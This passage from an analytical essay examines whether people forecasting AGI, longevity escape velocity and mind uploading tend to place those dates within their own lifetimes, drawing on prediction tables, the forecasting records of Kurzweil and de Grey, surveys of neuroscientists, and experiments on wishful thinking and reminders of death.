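| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | about 2000 | AI that can "do taxes end-to-end for my small business" | 2028 (median) | 3 |
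| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 1985 | "AGI" | By January 2029 | 4 |
| Scott Alexander, blogger | 1984 | AI "able to replace >50% of humans" | By 2030 | 5 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 1983 | AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | 2027–28 | 2–3 |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | 1983 | AI better at "any job that you can do on the other side of a screen" | 2026 | 1 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, blogger | 1979 | "a typical AGI definition" | 2031 (median) | 6 |
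| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 1976 | AI able to "invent their own hypotheses" in science | 2028–30 | 3–5 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 1971 | AI "smarter than any human at anything" | By 2026 | 1 |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | 1955 | "world-class mathematicians" that are AI | 2026 | 1 |
| Paul Schrader, film director | 1946 | "the first AI feature" film | 2027 | 2 |

Patel was about 25 that year and Schrader turned 79, yet the dates they named are a year apart. If Patel had chosen a date just before his death, he would have named one around 2075.

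The correlation between age and horizon in the table is nonetheless about −0.4, which looks much more like anchoring than anything in the surveys. It comes almost entirely from the last two rows, Schmidt and Schrader, and falls to about −0.1 without them. Those two were predicting an AI mathematician and an AI-made film, which are easier to achieve than a machine that can do everything. Even with them included, each extra year of age goes with a date only about sixteen days nearer. The correlation can still be −0.4 because the horizons hardly vary.

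Choosing ten other people could easily reverse the sign. A reader of jessicata's list had the impression that older people, usually those with a research background, expected AI to improve later. Their employers may explain this difference. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities, and found the academics more sceptical that AI research would become self-reinforcing and produce explosive growth. If the professors on a list are older than the company staff, a difference between employers will look like an effect of age. Jessicata calls the list a convenience sample and warns that a selection effect favours people who expect impressive AI soon.

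### Short horizons and Kelly's law

All ten dates in the table fall within the forecaster's expected lifetime, which is consistent with Kelly's law. They do not support the claim that dates cluster near the end of life, because none falls within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Schrader's is the closest, at about seven years before it.

The perfect record is weak evidence. A 25-year-old could fail Kelly's law only by predicting AI more than fifty years away, and someone who expects it in three years could fail only if he is already well into his nineties. Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 22 percent thought AI could already match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and another 44 percent expected it to do so within five years. The poll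 is small and may not be representative, but nearly everyone in those two groups must satisfy Kelly's law, regardless of how they feel about dying.

Whether survey answers fit Kelly's law can depend on how the question is worded. In the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, or 18 years ahead. A respondent aged up to about 65 who gave that date could expect to live to see it, which fits the law. When the survey asked when every occupation could be automated, the median was 2098, which contradicts the law because it is 74 years ahead and too late for almost any adult to see.

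The second question would be better for studying age. When most answers lie within five years, a 75-year-old has no need to shorten his forecast, so the lack of an age difference in recent predictions is weak evidence that older people don't care whether they live to see the result. When typical answers fall after everyone's death, a forecaster who wants to see the result has to give a much earlier date than his colleagues, and the older he is, the earlier that date has to be.

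## Whether the pattern holds for technologies that could save the forecaster

The published tests cover predictions of human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone from death. AI Impacts therefore allows that the law could still hold for uploading or the singularity. The same reasoning applies to life extension.

Forecasters of life extension mostly give dates for longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than a year of remaining life expectancy per year. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey popularised the idea. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) explains that at the ages when most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10 percent with each year of age. If death rates at every age also fell by 10 percent a year, a person's risk would stay about the same as they grew older.

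Under those conditions, a small difference in birth date makes a large difference in lifespan. Someone who gets the first therapies barely in time spends many frail years at high risk and gains perhaps two or three decades, while someone slightly younger never becomes frail. De Grey calculated that the first person to reach 1,000 is probably only 5 to 10 years younger than the first to reach 150. If the hope of escaping death influences any predicted dates, it should influence the dates predicted for these therapies.

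### Asking the same person again

Zhang and colleagues followed researchers for only three years, whereas Kurzweil and de Grey have been giving dates for more than twenty. The table shows what a man born in 1950 would predict under three rules, using rough US life expectancies.

| Year and age | Date tied to expected death | Always twenty years ahead | Date from a steady trend |
|---|---|---|---|
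| 2000, aged 50 | 2030 | 2020 | 2030 |
| 2010, aged 60 | 2032 | 2030 | 2030 |
| 2020, aged 70 | 2035 | 2040 | 2030 |

According to US figures quoted in 24 Kanal's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо*, surviving from 60 to 61 adds three months to a man's expected age at death. Over twenty years, such gains move his expected date of death by only about five years, which is hard to distinguish from a steady trend when forecasts come in round numbers. A hopeful forecaster may not move his prediction even that much. If he chose 2030 when he was 50, he has no reason to choose a later date because he now expects to live until 2035.

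A forecaster's constant date is therefore informative only in certain cases. Hope of rescue is a poor explanation for a date that falls decades before his death or well after it. A constant date is also informative when the trend behind it slows, because a forecaster who relies on the trend should then move the date later, even past his own death.

### Kurzweil's constant dates

In a 2005 book, Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test in 2029, when he will be 81, and that the singularity would come in 2045. He still gave 2045 in a lecture in October 2025, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*. His date for the singularity was 40 years away in 2005 and 20 years away in 2025, so he hasn't kept it a fixed distance ahead.

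Kurzweil derives the date from the price of computing. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument. In the early 2030s, he predicts, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second. If the world is then spending a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's purchases will add at least 10²⁶ computations per second, which is his estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ computations per second and a year's purchases to provide a billion times today's human brainpower, which he calls the singularity.

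This calculation doesn't use his age, but he had to choose the threshold. AI Impacts sees no clear reason why a billionfold excess should be the turning point rather than the events of the early 2030s. By his figures, computing gets a billion times cheaper in about fourteen years, so a threshold of a thousand would have put the singularity in the mid-2030s, when he will be in his late eighties. That lower threshold would have suited him better if he had wanted the singularity itself to save him.

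The threshold also seems to have changed while the date stayed the same. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as expecting a billionfold increase in intelligence by 2045, but in the 2025 lecture he said a millionfold. He may have been speaking loosely, but if he meant it, a target a thousand times smaller should be reached years sooner on the same trend.

We can't tell from the 2029 date whether Kurzweil relied on the trend or on his own lifespan, because both lead to about the same year. In 2005 he was 57, and an American man of that age could expect to live to about 80, which put his expected death close to 2029. His bet with Kapor is a third reason for him to keep the date.

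### Dates for escape velocity

Kurzweil's forecasts of life extension have moved much more. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, published in January 2001, he said the human lifespan would be growing by "more than a year every year within ten years". The programmer Dan Luu, who graded the old predictions of well-known futurists, reads this as unbounded life expectancy by 2011 and found that by 2016 Kurzweil was predicting it for 2029. The table lists Kurzweil's dates alongside those of de Grey, who was born in April 1963.

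| Forecaster | Statement | Age then | Date | Years ahead | Age at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | January 2001 | 52 | By 2011 | 10 | 63 |
| Kurzweil | 2016 | 68 | By 2029 | 13 | 81 |
| Kurzweil | 2024 | 76 | By 2030 | 6 | 82 |
| Kurzweil | October 2025 | 77 | About 2032 | 7 | 84 |
| De Grey | June 2004 | 41 | Probably 2029 or later | 25 or more | 66 or more |
| De Grey | December 2004 | 41 | 2024 | 20 | 61 |
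| De Grey | July 2011 | 48 | 2036 (even chance) | 25 | 73 |
| De Grey | April 2016 | 52 | 2036–41 (even chance) | 20–25 | 73–78 |
| De Grey | March 2021 | 57 | 2036 (even chance) | 15 | 73 |
| De Grey | March 2024 | 60 | 2036–39 | 12–15 | 73–76 |

Luu says that Kurzweil pushes the date back by more than one year per year. That was true up to 2016, when the date had moved 18 years in 15. Since then it has moved only about three years in nine. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports that his latest book gives 2030, and Ynetnews still gave about 2032 in July 2026, when he was 78.

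The recent dates fit the end-of-life claim well. An American man of 68 could expect to live to about 84, and a man of 77 to about 87, which puts Kurzweil's expected death at roughly 2032 and then 2035. His predicted dates, 2029 and then 2032, each fall three years earlier. The 2001 date doesn't fit, because it came more than fifteen years before he could expect to die.

The recent dates have a less personal explanation. Kurzweil expects AI to cause the medical breakthroughs, partly by replacing human trials with simulated ones. If he is confident of human-level AI in 2029, he has reason to expect escape velocity at about the same time, whatever his age.

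Kurzweil's evidence from actual lifespans has meanwhile weakened. In 2001 he wrote that "we're adding almost a half a year every year". Luu puts the real figures at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. According to 24 Kanal, Kurzweil now says that research gives back about four months for each year lived. He may not be measuring quite the same thing, but by his own figures the rate has fallen from almost six months to about four, over a period in which it should have more than doubled. A forecaster who relied on that trend alone would have moved the date well past 2032.

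### De Grey's moving forecast

De Grey, who trained as a computer scientist, wanted to defeat ageing long before he had a plan. MIT Technology Review's *Do you want to live forever* reports that he has seen ageing as "something we need to fix" since childhood, but took up biology only after marrying a geneticist in 1991.

De Grey's two statements from 2004 show how noisy such data are. In June he wrote in a scientific journal that effective human therapies would probably take at least 25 years and could take 100. In December he told the BBC that his programme should be working in humans in 20 years, according to The Kurzweil Library's *‘We will be able to live to 1,000’* (2004). It is hard to measure a drift of a few months a year when a predicted date can move five years in six months, perhaps because the audience changed. De Grey (2007), in *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*,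 was vaguer, expecting something functionally equivalent to full control of ageing within a few decades.

From 2011 he usually gave a year with even odds. Inquirer's *Gerontologist predicts docs may cure aging* reports the forecast of 25 years and his view that doctors could have the tools within his own lifetime. According to Fight Aging!'s *Reporting on the Longevity Leaders Conference*, he shortened his estimate from 20 years to 18 around 2019 because of evidence that different kinds of ageing damage influence one another. The 2024 figure, from Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans by 20 Years*, is for a slightly different event, the first therapies that add a few decades of healthy life.

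His predicted date hardly moved between 2011 and 2024, so he was not forecasting a fixed number of years ahead during that period. The steady date is consistent with a forecast tied to his lifespan, since a British man of his age can expect to live into the 2040s, but it is equally consistent with a research plan that is roughly on schedule. In a recent podcast with Peter McCormack, he again gave an even chance within 12 to 15 years, which would be 2038 to 2041 if counted from 2026.

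De Grey's earlier dates are harder to interpret because of funding. In a discussion under Fight Aging!'s *The Actuarial Press Interviews Aubrey de Grey*, the blog's editor explained that the 25-year forecast had always depended on significant funding, originally about $100 million a year. A forecast of 25 years from the time the money arrives will stay at 25 years until it does, so it will look like a fixed horizon even if he has thought carefully about the work.

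De Grey also doesn't claim that he will be saved. In the 2016 interview he said that "nobody has the faintest idea how long it's going to take" and gave at least a 10 percent chance that it would take another century. If escape velocity came by his even-odds date, he thought he had a "fair chance of benefiting". One reader calculated that a man of his age had about a 70 percent chance of surviving until then. Combined with the even odds, that gives him at least a 35 percent chance of being saved. The forecast is hopeful, but someone choosing dates purely for comfort could have picked earlier ones.

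Kurzweil's and de Grey's dates both slipped by about as many years as had passed, or more, while the men were younger, and slipped more slowly after that. A defender of the survival motive could say that a date slips freely while there is time to spare and stops when it approaches the forecaster's death. That would explain Kurzweil at 68 fairly well, but it works less well for de Grey, because his date settled when he was 48 and still left him seven or eight years to spare.

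### Moravec, Vinge and Minsky

Hans Moravec, Vernor Vinge and Marvin Minsky mostly predicted when intelligent machines would arrive, rather than when medicine could save people from dying. Their forecasts are relevant here because Moravec and Minsky championed uploading, and Vinge popularised the singularity. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* summarises the forecasts by Moravec and Vinge, and one by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

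| Forecaster | Born | Statement | What he predicted | Age at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1948 | 1978 | Machines that think as well as people from about 1988, if software kept pace | 40 |
| Moravec | 1948 | 2009 | AI rivalling human intelligence well before 2050 | 101 at most |
| Vinge | 1944 | 1993 | The singularity in less than thirty years | 79 at most |
| Minsky | 1927 | 1967 | Artificial intelligence largely solved within a generation | About 65 to 70 |
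| Legg | About 1973 | 2009 | Human-level AI in 2028, on average | About 55 |

Moravec's first date would have arrived when he turned 40. His 1988 book *Mind Children* gave a date decades later, close to the one he forecast in 2009. He based both the original and later dates on trends in computer hardware, which shows that a date derived from a trend can move a long way even if the trend continues. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months to two years, a forecaster who decides that the brain is a thousand times more powerful than he thought must add another ten doublings, or 15 to 20 years. Moravec's later date is too vague to compare with his lifespan, because he could plausibly live to 2030, when he will be 81, but in 2049 he would be 101.

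Vinge seems to be an almost perfect example of the end-of-life claim. The thirty years he gave for his prediction ended in 2023, and he died in March 2024, aged 79. But in a 1995 *Wired* interview with Kevin Kelly, he called the arrival of machines smarter than people "the end of the human era". Kelly's later law covers only favourable predictions. If Vinge's date matched his lifespan without his hoping to be saved, other people's dates can too.

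Minsky became less definite as he got older. At about 40 he expected the main problem of AI to be solved within a generation, and in 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away (he later denied having said this). In a later statement, which appears as 2070 in Kelly's chart, he allowed anything from 5 to 500 years. Minsky believed in uploading, but he did not become more insistent on an early date as he approached his death in 2016, contrary to what we would expect if hope determined his predictions.

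Legg's forecast is the most useful of these for telling whether a date comes from a trend or from the forecaster's lifespan. He based his date of 2028 on progress in neuroscience and AI and on what remained to be done, and he reaffirmed it in 2012. It falls some thirty years before he can expect to die, and fear of death would not have led him to choose it over 2045. But he was forecasting human-level AI, so his case shows only that a constant date need not have anything to do with death.

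### Neuroscientists on uploading

Neuroscientists expect uploading far later than its enthusiasts do. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They asked by what year someone would have made a whole brain emulation, which they defined as a digital version of a brain whose responses would be indistinguishable from the original's.

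| Brain | 10 percent confident by | 50 percent confident by | 90 percent confident by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a tiny worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These figures are the median answers. A neuroscientist who was 25 at the time would be 126 in 2125. Even at the 10 percent date, she would be about 76. The answers are coarse because the form offered no year between 2095 and 2125, but no reasonable rounding would bring the median within a respondent's lifetime.

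This is strong evidence that the within-lifetime claim fails for uploading among people who study the brain. Few of them dismissed the idea altogether, as only about a tenth put the chance of anyone ever emulating a human brain below 10 percent. They presumably want to live as much as other people do, so that wish alone is not enough to make people predict an early date.

The survey also avoided an obvious selection effect, because the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory and gave believers in uploading no special reason to reply. But response rates were low, at 12.1 percent for the memory specialists and 7.3 percent for the larger group, who had attended a computational neuroscience conference. The organisers' sympathies would, if anything, have favoured earlier dates, since Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing that we should abolish death and Kendziorra works for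 a foundation concerned with preserving bodies.

In AI research, the people working most directly on the problem were the most optimistic. With uploading, the best-known optimists come from computing, while the neuroscientists who would have to explain how a brain stores a memory are more doubtful. The difference between neuroscientists and enthusiasts doesn't show that hope led the enthusiasts to predict earlier dates, since people who expect uploading soon are also more likely to write books about it.

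The one notable effect of age was that older respondents gave lower odds that a well-preserved brain would retain memories that someone could decode (a rank correlation of −0.23). On the survival view, one might expect the opposite, because older people are more likely to need preservation. Older respondents may have given lower odds because they trained when neuroscientists thought differently about memory. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues included the predicted dates in the same analysis but do not discuss any relation between age and date.

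### Researchers on ageing

There appears to be no comparable survey of ageing researchers, so their views are known mainly from interviews. *In Methuselah's Mould* (2004) quotes the biologist David Sinclair, who hoped to give people an extra five healthier years and said "We won't be seeing any Methuselahs around". The demographer James Vaupel thought life expectancy would keep rising by about 2.5 years a decade, which would take it from 85, the figure for Japanese women, to 100 in six decades. Vaupel was born in 1945, so he would have had to live to about 119 to see this.

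Vaupel and Kurzweil both extrapolated from rising lifespans. Vaupel extended the trend in a straight line, so life expectancy rises by three months every year and never reaches escape velocity. Kurzweil assumed that the gains would accelerate. Hope could influence such a forecast through the choice of curve, and the forecaster could still defend every later step of the calculation.

Gains in life expectancy mostly slowed between 1990 and 2019 in some of the world's longest-lived populations, according to 2024 research by S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, as described by 24 Kanal. The researchers consider radical life extension unlikely this century unless scientists substantially slow biological ageing. Olshansky calls longevity escape velocity "voodoo demography". Another ageing researcher, Sataro Goto, said in *Slight chemical damage due to drinking modest amount of sake* that he did not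 think any intervention would extend the maximum lifespan.

Specialists disagree even about whether lifespan has a limit. *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections* contrasts researchers who argue for a fixed biological limit with others who point to falling death rates among people in their eighties and nineties. Sinclair has become more optimistic, and said in 2023, at 53, that he thinks the first person to live to 150 has already been born. A baby living to 150 would not save Sinclair, so his prediction doesn't clearly show hope growing with age.

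The geneticist George Church is closer to the enthusiasts. In August 2025, aged 70, he said he would not be surprised if escape velocity came in 2050. He would be about 95 by then, and an average man his age can expect to live to about 85. Two months later Kurzweil, who is about six years older, gave a date of 2032. Nearer dates don't come only from older men, since de Grey, who is younger than both, also expects escape velocity well before Church does.

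### What nobody has tested

Maes's lost chart is the only known attempt to compare uploading forecasts with the forecasters' ages. No such attempt is known for escape velocity. Nobody seems to have asked a large group of believers for a predicted date and a year of birth, then compared the answers with the chance baseline. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues recorded neuroscientists' ages and predicted dates, so they could test the relation in that group with their existing data.

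A sudden change in someone's health would be a better test than waiting for people to age. Suppose a woman of 60 expects uploading in 2050, then learns that she probably has ten years to live. She has learned nothing new about neuroscience, so her forecast should not change if she based it on a trend or a fixed horizon. If her date depends on her hope of escaping death, it should move to the mid-2030s. A researcher would need to record many people's forecasts before they were diagnosed and ask them again afterwards.

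## Whether wishes and fears move predicted dates

Desirability bias means judging an outcome more likely, or nearer, because one wants it. A patient would show this bias if she moved her predicted date for mind uploading earlier after a bad diagnosis. Psychologists have mostly looked for this bias in card games and sports, where they know the true odds or soon learn the result.

### Card games and competitions

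Wishes and expectations often go together. Before the US presidential election of 1932, 93 percent of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, while 73 percent of Hoover's supporters expected a Hoover victory. But people may back a candidate because they expect him to win, as Krizan and Windschitl (2007) point out in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*. Overoptimism doesn't prove wishful thinking either, because it can come from ignorance. A forecaster who predicted AI too early may just have underestimated how hard the problem was.

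They therefore reviewed only experiments in which the researchers controlled which outcome people wanted, and found 17 reports. In the earliest, from 1951, Marks told children how many picture cards each pack contained and asked whether they expected to draw one. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected a picture if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. Adults' answers were much less extreme. The table gives the review's averages, which leave out the children.

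| Task | What people gave | Samples | People | Average effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | A yes-or-no prediction | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 |
| Games of chance | A probability or level of confidence | 9 | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations |
| Competitions and other realistic events | A probability | 5 | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations |

An odds ratio of 2.26 means, for example, that if 40 percent of people predict a card that would cost them money, 60 percent predict it when it would win them money. This substantial effect disappears when people have to give a probability. A likely reason is that someone who knows half the cards are marked can answer "50 percent", whereas a yes-or-no prediction requires a guess, and people may as well guess what they want. Collections of AI predictions consist mostly of single years, which wishes can influence in a similar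 way. Wishes may have less influence on a forecaster who gives a full range of probabilities.

Wishes also seem to affect predictions only when people have some evidence. In an experiment by William Klein, participants stood to win $15 if a particular person won a dot-estimating contest. The prize made them more optimistic only if they had first heard how one round went. This fits the earlier point that hope can influence a predicted date only where the evidence allows several dates.

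These experiments may understate the effect of wishes on distant dates. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain themselves when they know somebody will check their predictions, and a man who predicts that uploading will arrive just before he dies won't have to face the result for decades. But they also note that people may lower their expectations to avoid disappointment. A cautious believer might deliberately expect immortality late because narrowly missing it would be a severe disappointment.

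The review also excludes outcomes that people could influence, because a runner who badly wants to win will train harder and so has a better chance. Some people who want AI soon are building it, and if their enthusiasm speeds up the work, predicting a slightly earlier date is accurate.

### Football fans over a season

A prize of a few dollars creates a much weaker preference than the wish to live. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, doubted that laboratory results based on such prizes applied to strong preferences, so they studied American football fans instead. They asked fans to predict every game of the 2008 season, week by week, and paid them for accuracy. Their analysis covers the 386 fans who completed at least 14 of the 17 surveys.

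These fans picked their favourite team to win 69 percent of its games, although it won only half. They were about 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite. The difference was still 16 points after Massey and colleagues allowed for the bookmakers' odds, the quality of the teams and how much the fans knew about them. Each week half of the fans rated how much they wanted their team to win, and the more they wanted a win, the more optimistic they were about the game.

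By the end of the season, the fans' predictions for their own team followed the actual results more closely, but they were as biased after four months as after four weeks. A technology forecaster gets far less feedback. He could learn a great deal about which problems in AI are hard and still lean towards early dates.

This is good evidence that strong wishes influence predictions, though nobody assigned the fans to their teams, so the groups of fans may have differed in ways the controls missed. The fans predicted who would win games with fixed dates, not when something would happen.

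### From a likelier outcome to a nearer date

A bias in likelihoods can become a bias in dates. Suppose a man of 50 expects to live another 30 years. On the evidence, he thinks uploading has the same chance of arriving in each year and is as likely as not to arrive within 60 years. The chance that it arrives in time for him is

1 − 0.5^(30/60) = 29 percent.

He has to raise that figure by 21 points, to 50 percent, to believe that uploading will more likely than not save him. In two experiments that Krizan and Windschitl describe, Price put people into arbitrary teams and asked them to judge who would throw a dart closest to the bull's-eye. The judgments of opposing teams differed by only 3 to 10 points. If hope added 10 points to the man's estimate, his median predicted wait would fall from 60 years to about 42, still 12 years too long.

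If his honest estimate were instead 35 years, the chance of uploading within 30 years would be 45 percent, and hope would have to add only 5 points to reach 50 percent. Ordinary wishful thinking could therefore move a predicted date from just after someone's death to just before it, but it would not bring a distant date within their lifetime. The result would be a small excess of dates just before death, about the size of effect that Sotala's 37 gaps can't rule out.

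A general wish for a technology would also make everyone predict earlier dates, whatever their age. Dates would depend on lifespan only if forecasters responded to a deadline. The experiment that came closest to testing this was by Bar-Hillel and Budescu, who asked people how likely the Dow Jones index was to move by 20 points or more in a given week. Some would get a ticket for a $75 lottery if it did, and others if it didn't. The tickets made no difference to their estimates, although a $20 prize for accuracy may have suppressed any bias.

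A researcher could test directly whether a deadline influences the dates people predict by promising half of a group a prize if some technology arrives by 2028, and the other half the same prize if it arrives by 2030. Everyone would then name the year they expect it to arrive. If the deadline does influence predictions, the second half should name later years than the first, although both have the same evidence.

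### Reminders of death

A deadline set by death may affect people differently from one set by a lottery. Terror management theory holds that people have psychological defences that keep them from dwelling on the knowledge that they will die. One defence is to hold more tightly to a worldview that gives life meaning, such as patriotism. The theory predicts that people reminded of death will defend their worldview more strongly. If someone's worldview includes the singularity, a reminder of death might make that person more insistent that the singularity is coming, and perhaps that it is coming soon.

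In 1994, Greenberg and colleagues reported that Americans who had reflected on their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes how 21 US laboratories tried to repeat this with more than 2,200 people. About half of the laboratories followed a procedure that some of the original researchers had helped to design, and the rest worked out their own. Neither group found the effect. *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science* (Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues) gives the overall estimate as 0.07 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17).

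Defenders of the theory had two reasonable complaints. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, when American patriotism may have meant something unusual. At least one of the original researchers had said they would not run the study then. Chatard and colleagues also argued that the plan required at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory, and they found a significant effect when they kept only the laboratories that met this standard. Hoogeveen and colleagues then tried 45 sets of rules for whom to include, and most of their analyses gave evidence against an effect.

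The wider literature is large but weak. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, reviewed between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. The average study had only about 28 people in each condition, and only about a fifth to a quarter of the significant results would be likely to replicate. Chen and colleagues still concluded that some effects must be real.

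Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a scathing blog post about the review, goes further and argues that all the significant results could be false positives. It estimates that at most 43 percent are, with an interval from 20 to 100 percent, which doesn't establish that most of them are. The more defensible conclusion is that nobody can tell which of the hundreds of studies to trust.

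Newer replications suggest that it is easy to get people to think about death, but doubtful that doing so changes their other beliefs. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had 22 laboratories in 11 countries test 3,447 people, and confirmed that researchers can bring death-related thoughts to mind. But *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more experiments, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, that did not find the predicted increase in patriotism.

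The survival motive doesn't depend on this theory. People who want uploading to save them have a direct interest in its date, whereas Americans who agree with a patriotic essay don't extend their lives by doing so. So the failed replications remove a possible source of support for Maes's explanation but don't refute it. A closer test would be to remind people of death and then ask them for a date. If the effect were 0.07 standard deviations, and dates varied as widely as Armstrong and colleagues found, the reminder would move the average date by less than two years. Detecting that reliably would take about 3,200 people in each group.

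### How far ahead people can picture

Kelly's other explanation was that we cannot picture the world after our own death, so we don't place our forecasts there. For *Cognitive representations of the future* (2006), Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad ran a web survey in early 2004 that asked 572 people from 24 countries how clearly they could imagine the future over ten periods, ranging from up to one year ahead to more than a thousand. They reported that respondents' ability to imagine the future "goes 'dark' around 15-20 years" ahead. Respondents associated the word "future" with a point 15 years away on average, with a median of 10.

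The median respondent was 37 and could expect to live roughly another forty years. That person's ability to imagine the future therefore ended at about age 52 to 57, decades before their expected death. For a 65-year-old with 19 years left, the same limit of 15 to 20 years would fall close to the expected death, and the two would be easy to confuse.

Tonn and Conrad (2007), in *Thinking About the Future*, looked for effects of age in the same survey. If people can't imagine the future beyond their own deaths, the young should be able to imagine further ahead than the old. Tonn and Conrad found no significant relation between age and how clearly people imagined the future, which suggests that the limit is a number of years rather than the person's own death. But they averaged each person's answers over all ten periods, which could have hidden a real difference in some of them. Young and old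 should differ mainly between about 20 and 50 years ahead, since both can picture next year and neither will live to the year 3000. The respondents were also mostly well-educated Americans who had received the survey by email.

The first step of Kelly's argument, that rapid change makes the future hard to imagine, has some support. People who expected humanity's future to be radically different imagined it less clearly, as did people who thought change was too fast for them personally to control. Oddly, those who thought it was too fast for humanity to control imagined the future more clearly. The effects were small, and none links the limit of what respondents could imagine to their own deaths.

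How often people think about the future varies with age. In the Institute for the Future's *Survey Finds Majority of Americans Don’t Think about the Future* (2017), 53 percent of 2,818 American adults said they rarely or never thought about things 30 years away. Among seniors, it was 75 percent. Seniors were also more likely to say they rarely or never thought 10 years ahead, at 51 percent compared with 36 percent of all respondents. Remaining lifespan may explain the 30-year gap, since most seniors will not live that long, but it seems to explain the 10-year gap less well, since many seniors can expect to live another 10 years.

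The same survey found that people who had a brush with death, such as a potentially terminal diagnosis, were more likely to think often about the world 30 years from now. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the prospect of death cut off thoughts of the future. However, the Institute for the Future recruited its respondents through Facebook and Twitter, and it asked how often they thought about the future, not how well they could picture it.

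A limit of 15 to 20 years fits Kelly's explanation much less well than it fits the view that forecasters place breakthroughs a fixed number of years ahead. A forecaster who can't imagine the steps beyond that limit may date any large breakthrough near it, which could be one reason people of all ages say "twenty years". This is speculative, because the survey's respondents didn't date any technologies.

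### Events that people dread

If people predict breakthroughs within their own lifetimes because they hope to see them, they should have no such tendency with events they dread, and they may even predict later dates for them. The other explanations predict no such difference between hoped-for and dreaded events.

Human extinction is the clearest case for which there are figures. Tonn (2009), in *Beliefs about human extinction*, reports that 45 percent of almost 600 respondents to a web survey believed humans would become extinct. Many of them thought it could happen within 500 to 1,000 years, and others thought it was 5,000 or more years away. These dates fall long after the respondents' own deaths, as we would expect if hope sets the date. They fit poorly with Kelly's argument that people's picture of the future fades after 20 years, since respondents were willing to date an event centuries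 away.

Fear may not have pushed those dates back. Humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years, so a calm forecaster would also expect extinction to be a long way off. To separate the effect of fear from that of evidence, a survey would have to ask the same people to date a dreaded event and a welcome one that seemed about equally close. The link with imagination is also uncertain. Tonn found that people who expected extinction were better at imagining possible futures, but Tonn and Conrad, apparently using the same survey, had found that they imagined the future less clearly.

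Respondents to the web survey were optimistic about the near term and more pessimistic about the longer term. This pattern would appear if wishes and fears led people to predict good things sooner and bad things later, but also if respondents simply thought things were going well in 2004 and worried about the climate.

AI forecasts show much less sign that fear delays a date. Many in the AI Digest group predicted early dates and were seriously worried about the outcome. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *AI 2027* scenario has two endings, and in one AI kills nearly everybody. Vinge also gave a near date for the end of the human era. None of these people could have chosen a near date simply because it was comforting.

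They may have had other reasons to prefer an early date, such as getting attention for a warning, and people who predict early dates are more likely to speak up anyway. Advanced AI is also not a purely dreaded event. The same person can fear that it will kill him and hope that it will cure him, so an early date can fit his hopes as well as his fears. An engineered pandemic would be a cleaner comparison because nobody expects one to save them.

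### Whether people who expect AI to be good expect it sooner

AI Impacts proposed another check on wishful thinking, asking whether people who expect human-level AI to benefit society also expect it soon. If wishes bring predicted dates forward, the two expectations should be correlated.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers when AI would arrive and how it would affect humanity in the long run. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that the effect would be extremely good, 27 percent that it would be good on balance, 10 percent that it would be bad on balance, and 2 percent that it would be extremely bad. Although these researchers considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, their combined forecast did not give AI an even chance of arriving until 2060, about four decades after the survey.

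The contrast with the AI Digest group is evidence against wishful thinking. That group was far more worried than Zhang's researchers but expected human-level AI about thirty years sooner, even though it defined the term more demandingly. Much of the difference must come from progress in the years between the two surveys and from how the AI Digest found its respondents. Comparing two groups also can't show whether the more hopeful people within each group named earlier dates, which is what AI Impacts had in mind.

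Even a correlation within one group would be hard to interpret. Someone who expects AI in five years has reason to think there is too little time to make it safe, so an honest forecaster with an early date may expect a worse outcome, which could hide a real effect of hope. A positive correlation would be just as ambiguous, because people who are impressed by current systems may expect further progress to be both quick and beneficial. As with the voters of 1932, people could also come to like an outcome because they expect it. A more informative test would give randomly chosen people a persuasive account of AI's benefits, without new information about its rate of progress, and check whether they name earlier dates than people who didn't receive it.

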